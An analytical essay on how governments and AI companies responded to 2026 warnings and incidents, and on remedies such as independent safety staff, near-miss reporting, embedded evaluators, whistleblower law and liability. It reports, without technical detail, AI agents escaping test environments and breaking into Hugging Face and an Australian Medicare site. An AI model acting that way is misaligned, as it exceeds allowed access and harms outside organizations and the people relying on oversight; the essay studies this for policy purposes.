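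The partner was reportedly Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that concerns from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, led to the letter. Amazon stood to lose money if Anthropic lost customers, which made its warning more credible. The warning also concerned a specific model and came with a demonstration and an obvious remedy, so it had most of what helps persuade officials.

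But the government also had a grievance against Anthropic. In February, Trump had told agencies to stop using the company's models after it refused to drop contract terms barring their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the June letter. According to Rozenshtein, officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities. If those models could do the same hacking, withdrawing Anthropic's prevented very little harm.

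About two weeks later, the Commerce Department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Both models were fully available again on 1 July. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, reports that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. That suggests officials' concerns extended beyond Anthropic, though dislike of the company may still have played a part.

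Critics with very different politics thought the government had introduced licensing without admitting it. The Center for American Progress, a liberal research group, wrote that early access had become voluntary "in name only". The free-market R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the letter imposed the approval system that the order had disclaimed ten days earlier, with even less process. In October the government still had not published its framework for early access. A company that doesn't know the rules may ask permission for everything, or stop telling officials about problems that could lead to another letter.

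### The White House Accord and the bills in Congress

By September 2026 the public knew that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and that an Anthropic model had attacked three organizations during tests. On 29 September Trump hosted the industry's leaders, and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named with Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and oversight by directors. The White House was considering whether to make them binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

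On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, gives them:

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for checking that models don't enter computer systems in unexpected ways |
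| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent committee of directors review compliance |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the Accord as "nonbinding". The Accord's deadlines still make it more useful than a general promise, because in January anyone can ask each company to name its auditor. But a company could meet every deadline with a weak auditor and low standards, since it uses its own standards.

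Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI by early December. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and all three would leave stricter state laws in place. They differ in what they would require of companies:

| Proposal | Main difference |
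|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm to third parties, and possible limits on how fast abilities grow |

Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, its main protections would start in July 2028. A lot can change in that time. Eight weeks separated Anthropic's April announcement from the June order, and less than four months separated the order from the Accord.

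### The European Union

The EU had the strongest binding law and wrote it before the accidents. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared, and the Act came into force in August 2024. The general-purpose rules have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

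That date fell three weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face, but European lawmakers had chosen it two years earlier.

At almost the same time, the EU postponed another part of the Act, which places new duties on companies that sell AI for high-risk purposes such as hiring, credit or medical devices. The duties were to begin in August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July moved the deadlines to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready and that it should reduce the burden on business. The postponed rules mostly protect individuals from unfair or faulty decisions, so the delay is weak evidence of how seriously the EU takes catastrophic risk.

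In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their agents' break-ins, including whether any had affected organizations in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

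### Australia and the Medicare breach

In April 2026 Australia still planned to rely on its existing laws, which "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks according to the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026). The next month its Department of Home Affairs warned other agencies that AI could cut the time needed for an attack from days to hours. It told them to fix neglected security basics, as iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports.

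Early on 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics website run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and took data that was not public. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and texts that the government gave to parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

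OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, while reviewing billions of earlier runs. OpenAI did not tell Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an address where members of the public report security flaws. The email described a "security vulnerability" that a model had found and used. Staff at the agency responsible for Medicare noticed it about a day and a half later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email.

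The news therefore took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. For up to 54 days, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. It then took at least 29 days to tell the Australian government, where the news took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office. These delays need different remedies. A rule requiring companies to report such breaches within 72 hours would have saved almost four weeks, but it would not have helped OpenAI discover the breach sooner or stopped the email from looking like a routine bug report.

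Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). On 10 November his government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could impose large penalties on companies that break mandatory safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents quickly. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that ministers accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including one to consider making it a crime for a company not to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm.

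Albanese said the direct effects of the breach had been minor but that a similar one elsewhere might be more serious, which is a sensible way to treat a small accident. The government was already preparing AI laws for 2027 and calling for tighter rules before it learned of the breach, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). The breach probably made the plans stricter, and it is clearly why they emphasize prompt reporting. None of the new duties is law yet.

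### China

Since August 2023, China has required companies to assess and register many public chatbots before release. But officials designed the rules mainly to control what the chatbots tell people.

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on global AI governance. The essay warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human control, and that a rapid, self-reinforcing increase in AI's abilities could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

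On 3 November China's economic planning agency had promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. Neither that promise nor the essay placed a new duty on any company. A month is too short to judge whether China will act, and the essay may partly be an argument for the kind of international governance China prefers. Still, the essay weakens American officials' claim that China would not take such risks seriously. If Chinese leaders believe the essay, a mutual slowdown is more likely to work, though a cautious American official would still want to see what Chinese companies had to give up.

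### Did governments move only after events?

The table sets each response against the forecasts or tests that officials had and the accidents they knew about.

| Response | Forecast or test before it | Accident before it | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order, October 2023 | Statement on extinction risk, May 2023 | No major one | Binding reports, revoked January 2025 |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | The same | No major one | Voluntary |
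| US reply to Gladstone, March 2024 | Gladstone report | No major one | No new measure |
| EU AI Act, August 2024 | Several years of forecasts | Smaller harms | Binding, in stages |
| US order, 2 June 2026 | Mythos tests, April 2026 | Misuse by hackers, but no major accident | Voluntary for companies |
| US export controls, 12 June 2026 | Demonstration by an outside tester | None from these models | Binding, lifted by 1 July |
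| White House Accord, September 2026 | OpenAI's Critical finding on Astra, August 2026 | Hugging Face and Medicare breaches | Voluntary, with dates |
| Chinese promise of faster legislation, November 2026 | Concern about loss of control | Foreign companies' accidents | Not yet law |
| Australian plan, November 2026 | Home Affairs warning, May 2026 | Medicare breach | Not yet law |
| EU investigations, planned for December or January | None needed | Break-ins by agents | Binding powers, not yet used |

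Biden's reporting duty, the EU's rules and the export controls on Anthropic were the three binding measures that had taken effect on frontier models, and all three came before the accidents of July 2026. The claim that governments moved only after events is therefore false if taken literally. The responses that followed those accidents were promises, plans and requests for information.

People who make the claim could answer that ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and the Mythos announcement were events too. Both made AI's abilities suddenly visible, much as Sputnik did for rockets. But if every striking new model counts as an event, almost any response will come soon after one. If such events occurred at random, once a month on average, a government that acted on a random date would have a 63% chance of acting within a month after one and an 86% chance of acting within two. Such events were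 probably more frequent than that in 2026.

A government's plans from before the event are more informative. The EU's powers would have begun on 2 August 2026 even if no agent had escaped. Australia would probably have passed some AI law in 2027, but perhaps without a regulator that could punish late reporting. Mythos clearly led to the June order, since six months earlier the White House had been trying to remove AI rules. Nobody outside the administration can tell how much of the Accord was ready before the summer.

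Governments seem to have responded to forecasts with measures that placed little burden on companies, such as reports and declarations, and sometimes with laws that took years to write. They did not take quick or burdensome action on forecasts alone. The measure that placed the greatest burden on a company came after a demonstration that a specific model could do something dangerous. Officials may therefore act before a disaster if someone can show them the danger directly.

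The 2023 executive order and the EU's rules for general-purpose models were both based on forecasts, but only the EU's rules have survived. The legal form probably mattered more than the evidence, because a president can revoke an executive order in a day, while repealing an EU law takes the agreement of the European Parliament and most member states.

### Disbelief, cost, law and lobbying

Officials who believe a warning but think one precaution costs too much should still accept cheaper ones. Rejecting a cheap precaution therefore suggests that they don't believe the warning. The clearest sign of disbelief is the repeal of the reporting duty in 2025, because sending existing test results to the government cost companies little. Even this case is uncertain, because Republicans objected to much else in Biden's order, and the reporting duty may have been repealed only because it was part of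 that order.

The delay in May 2026 looks different, because the officials who summoned bankers over Mythos and ordered agencies to strengthen their defences clearly believed that AI could help hackers. They disagreed about how much early access would hurt American companies. Some of them may still have thought human extinction far-fetched. Leaders' public statements are a poor guide to what they believe. In September Trump called executives' appeals for a slowdown a "hoax", but he also signed a safety accord with their companies that month.

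Lobbying is hard to separate from honest disagreement here, because the executives who opposed the May draft also knew best how much a 90-day wait would hurt them. CSIS thinks the 30-day period was probably a compromise between officials worried about security and others who sympathized with the industry. The executives' opposition is well documented, but its effect is unclear because Trump had his own reasons to hesitate. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration's openness to outside interests undermines trust in its oversight. It would help to know whether officials asked anyone without a financial stake to estimate the harm from waiting.

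Sometimes no office had clear responsibility. In 2021, officials believed the Harris brothers but sent them elsewhere. In the June order, Trump put the Treasury in charge of the clearinghouse for software flaws, although CSIS points out that most of the government's cybersecurity expertise is in other departments.

Legal limits can stop officials who believe a warning and are willing to act on it. American export law had not traditionally covered foreigners who use software over the internet, so the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend it to them. An essay in the Harvard Law Review calls the export rules a "strained fit" for what the Commerce Department did in June. The administration had created one obstacle itself in 2025 by rescinding a Biden-era rule that put the inner workings of some models on the export control list. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation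 Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the government little room to regulate models that anyone can download.

The EU has a similar problem because its AI Act exempts research, and the agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped during testing. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risk, but lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. If the Act does not cover such tests, the Commission could not fine anyone for them, even if it believed every warning about them.

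## Which safeguards make an organization more likely to act

A warning is more likely to change a decision when it reaches somebody who can stop the work and who would face consequences for ignoring it. Most remedies for ignored warnings address one of these two conditions. Nearly all the evidence about them comes from spaceflight, aviation and other older industries, because AI companies have only recently begun to try them.

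### Safety staff who can stop the work

In 1986, after the Challenger disaster, NASA created a safety office whose head reported directly to the agency's administrator. Its staff were supposed to be able to object to a launch without going through the managers responsible for the schedule.

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. Foam had come off on more than 80% of the flights for which NASA had pictures, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked three times for images of the wing, but managers did not obtain any.

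The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the old patterns had returned. Engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. Safety staff went to the important meetings but challenged very little, and many of them were funded by the programmes they were supposed to check. The board recommended a separate engineering authority, funded by headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule.

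One of the board's models was SUBSAFE, the safety programme the US Navy created after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963. Before a submarine can dive without restrictions, engineers who are independent of its budget and schedule must use documents and test results to certify that its hull and its defences against flooding are sound. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. It has since lost only one, Scorpion in 1968, which it had not certified. Better submarines probably explain part of the improvement.

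NASA's later reforms had mixed results. In 2006 its chief engineer and its chief safety officer opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because more foam might come off. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, arguing that the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. He had to take responsibility for that decision and give a reason for it. Discovery returned safely. The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without losing a crew. Even if the reforms had not made flights safer, the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights implies a 68% chance of 22 flights without a loss.

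For AI companies, Barkett and colleagues recommend safety staff whose decision to halt a release can't be reversed by the managers under pressure to ship it. They also want managers to answer safety objections in writing. Giving staff the power to halt releases will cause some false alarms. Suppose any of 20 engineers can halt a release, and each independently has a 2% chance of wrongly halting a safe one. A safe release will then be halted about a third of the time. If two engineers have to agree, that falls to 6%. But if only three of the engineers understand a real danger, and each has a 50% chance of recognizing it, requiring two to agree lowers the chance of a halt from 88% to 50%.

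### Confidential reports of near misses

In December 1974 an airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, because its crew had misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines.

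The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, collects reports of near misses. Pilots did not trust the Federal Aviation Administration with reports of their own mistakes, since it could suspend their licences, so NASA runs the system. Analysts read each report from a pilot, controller or mechanic, remove anything that identifies the sender, and alert the regulator or a manufacturer if they see a hazard. In return, the regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

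People clearly report more when they are protected. In 2001 Denmark made air traffic controllers' reports confidential and ended punishment for most honest mistakes. Controllers filed 15 reports in the year before the change and 980 in the year after. It is much harder to show that reports prevent crashes, because flying became safer for many other reasons over the same decades. The number of reports also can't show how common a hazard is, because it depends on who chooses to report.

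A reporting system can fail if staff stop trusting that it is confidential or if analysts receive more reports than they can follow up. At an AI company, it would help most when one team has noticed something odd that another team needs to know about to understand a problem, as with OpenAI's unauthorized message board before the Hugging Face incident. Public databases of AI incidents can't provide this information because they mostly contain what companies or journalists have already published.

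### Premortems

A premortem is a meeting held before a decision, in which the leader tells the team to imagine that the plan has failed badly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down why and reads their reasons aloud in turn, and the team then revises the plan. The psychologist Gary Klein popularized the method to counter silence and overconfidence. Because the team is asked to find faults, doing so no longer looks disloyal.

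The evidence for the premortem is thinner than its reputation suggests. In 2007 Klein cited a 1989 study as showing that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying its causes. But the study, by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, measured how many reasons people gave and what kind, not whether the reasons were right. In a 2010 experiment by Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins, 178 people assessed a university's plan for a flu epidemic. Doing a premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than listing its weaknesses or listing both its strengths and weaknesses. Lower confidence is an improvement only if the plan is bad, and a method that made people doubt good and bad plans equally would not help them choose.

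Premortems take so little effort that weak evidence may be enough to justify one. Before OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, a manager could have asked staff to imagine that the agents had attacked another company within a week and to explain how it happened. Somebody who knew about the message board might have mentioned it. But managers can also hold the meeting, record the answers and change nothing. Kroll and colleagues call safety work "risk-reduction rituals" when organizations do it without checking whether it makes anything safer.

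### Internal prediction markets

In an internal prediction market, employees bet on questions about their own company, such as whether a product will launch on time. If a contract pays $1 for an on-time launch and nothing otherwise, a price of 70 cents suggests a 70% chance. An engineer who knows about a hidden delay can profit by selling, without having to contradict a manager in a meeting. Selling lowers the price, so senior managers can see the bad news without relying on reports edited at each level below them.

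Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied prediction markets at Google, Ford and a third, unnamed company in *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015). The markets beat the companies' expert forecasters, reducing the average squared error by up to 25%. A 25% reduction makes a typical error about 13% smaller, a useful but modest improvement.

Google's markets also overestimated the chance of outcomes that were good for the company. In earlier work with Justin Wolfers, Cowgill and Zitzewitz had found that this bias was stronger among new employees and on days when Google's share price rose. More experienced traders bet against it, and it shrank over time. An AI company's market would therefore probably be most overoptimistic while the company is young, hiring fast and rising quickly in value, which is also when it most needs accurate forecasts.

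Cowgill and Zitzewitz measured how accurate the markets were, but accurate prices don't help if executives ignore them. Markets are also bad at pricing rare disasters. If a contract that pays $1 after a catastrophe costs 2 cents, and a trader thinks the true chance is 0.5%, betting against it ties up 98 cents for an expected gain of 1.5 cents. After a large enough catastrophe, nobody would collect their winnings. An AI company would do better to run markets on whether a test agent will leave its isolated environment this quarter, or whether the next model will reach a threshold. But the prices would reveal secrets if they leaked, and staff could profit from a bad result they had helped cause.

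### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outside testers used to receive a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Much of the danger also depends on a company's monitoring and procedures, which testers can't see by examining a finished model. An embedded evaluator has a different employer but works inside the company, where more of the evidence is. This arrangement could counter structural secrecy and the motivated reasoning of people who own shares in the company.

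On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". The team's six evaluators can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026).

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised similar access in September. A month after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms are narrower than METR's at Anthropic, as three of the arrangements show:

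| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Close to that of the company's own risk assessors | Selected models, training records and staff | A handful of models, selected tests and records |
| Limits on publishing | Anthropic can require some redactions but has no veto | OpenAI may ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |

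Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) confirms that Anthropic gave up its veto, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company kept the power to remove certain sensitive findings. The evaluators are the main source for the terms at OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain its own limits in public as an essential condition. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's.

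Apollo can't talk freely with OpenAI's staff. If employees whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contact Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that "nobody has access to internal Slack", where employees message one another. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

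Transluce's publication rule could matter most in an emergency. It would have prevented Transluce from publishing results about the unreleased model behind most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident. However, the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's unredacted findings. In 2023, such a report would have given OpenAI's directors a source of information besides the chief executive, whom they distrusted.

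Evaluators usually can't order a company to do anything, so their influence depends on who reads their findings. OpenAI says outside tests have shaped its release decisions, but no independent study has measured what embedding evaluators in companies adds. So far, high-access evaluation has changed how much the public knows. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", its threshold for dramatic acceleration. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic called it "plausible" that it had exceeded that factor. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it hid how close Anthropic was to the threshold.

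The public still can't see most of the evidence. A committee of British MPs asked Anthropic for an unredacted copy of METR's assessment of this speed-up. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December because the redacted material could help other developers. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and pointing out that a reason not to publish something is not a reason to keep it from MPs. That is a good answer to the commercial objection, provided the committee can keep the material confidential.

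Giving more people access to sensitive information increases the risk of leaks. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and tried to reach internal data in May. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but regards both incidents as near misses.

The evaluators' independence is also open to question. Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't cancel its supervisors' legal powers. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and that some METR staff have close social ties to AI company employees. METR acknowledges part of the problem in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which explains that METR's need for good relationships with companies led it to offer them a "silent exit option"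 and to contest relatively few redactions. Goodfire is in a more awkward position, since OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion.

Companies can also choose which assessors get access. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. A company may also want time to act on a fault before the public hears about it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) says that OpenAI's principles for assessors include such a delay. Delaying disclosure is standard practice for security flaws, which criminals could otherwise exploit, but it makes less sense for a finding that the company's managers ignored a warning.

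### Legal protection for people who warn

Employees are more likely to speak up if the company can't easily punish them for it. California's Senate Bill 53 covers only staff who work on serious safety incidents. It protects them if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

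The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects far more people than the Californian law, including contractors and former employees. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and normally respond within three months. A worker can also go straight to a regulator, and to the public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. But the report has to concern a breach of EU law, whereas the Californian law can cover a danger that breaks no rule. An engineer who saw an AI agent escape during a test might not know whether the AI Act's research exemption applied.

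Neither law clearly protects an engineer who simply tells an outside evaluator what is wrong. Companies can also narrow the Californian protection by giving risk work to a small team, since other staff who notice the same danger would then fall outside it. (California's general whistleblower law still protects them if they report something illegal.)

The best evidence on whistleblowing concerns fraud. In a 2010 paper, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, compared with 14% elsewhere. Money therefore seems to encourage people to come forward, but neither SB 53 nor the EU directive promises any. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, quit under pressure or lost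 responsibilities. An investigator can check a company's accounts for fraud, but a warning about a future model may rest on one person's judgement.

### Making the company pay

Liability addresses a different failure, in which managers believe a warning but ignore it because other people would suffer most of the harm. In the earlier example of a $20 billion harm, making the company pay half of the loss instead of 5% would lower the probability of harm at which it would act from 10% to 1%, close to society's threshold.

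Companies respond to changes in liability. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold parent companies responsible for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. Pat Akey and Ian Appel found in *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021) that the affected subsidiaries then increased their toxic emissions by 5% to 9%, largely because they spent less on controlling pollution.

But a company can't pay more than it has. If a firm worth $200 billion caused $2 trillion of damage, it would bear at most a tenth of the loss. Some businesses exploit this limit. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated in 1990 that attempts to escape liability for slow-acting hazards increased the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. Compulsory insurance would help with moderate harms, since insurers would charge careless companies more, but no insurer could cover a global catastrophe.

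Liability may also discourage people from recording warnings, because an engineer's memo can become evidence in court. Courts could counter this by treating a company that never looked for a danger at least as harshly as one that found it and responded reasonably. The law is changing slowly. New EU rules on defective products are due to cover software from 9 December 2026, but they mainly compensate individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data. They would not make an AI company pay most of the cost of a large attack on banks or hospitals.

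### Ranking the evidence

The ranking below, from strongest to weakest, gives most weight to evidence about what real organizations did.

| Remedy | Best evidence | Main weakness of that evidence | Where people have tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Pollution rose after a court weakened it | Pollution is frequent and measurable; AI catastrophes are not | Outside AI only |
| Confidential reporting | Danish reports rose from 15 to 980 in a year | More reports don't prove better decisions | Outside AI only |
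| Prediction markets | More accurate than experts at three firms | Accuracy, not action; optimism at Google | Ordinary business questions, not AI dangers |
| Whistleblower laws | Employees exposed more fraud where they could earn rewards | Industries differ in other ways, and the AI laws don't promise rewards | Outside AI only |
| Safety staff with power to halt | The Navy's record after 1963 | Few cases, and NASA's first reform failed | Mostly outside AI |
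| Premortems | Lower confidence in a flu plan | No evidence of better decisions | Outside AI only |
| Embedded evaluators | More disclosure about Anthropic's research | A few weeks of experience, and no comparison group | Only just begun in AI |

The remedies low in the table are those people know little about, and they may still work. Liability ranks first, but it would do little about a harm that could bankrupt the company many times over. An engineer with the power to halt a release might matter most in such cases.

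Thresholds set in advance don't appear in the table because companies keep rewriting them, which makes their effect hard to isolate.

AI companies release models often enough that they could themselves test the safeguards that take less effort. A company could hold a premortem before 20 of its next 40 releases, chosen at random. Someone who doesn't know which releases had a premortem could then count how many plans changed and how many faults appeared later.
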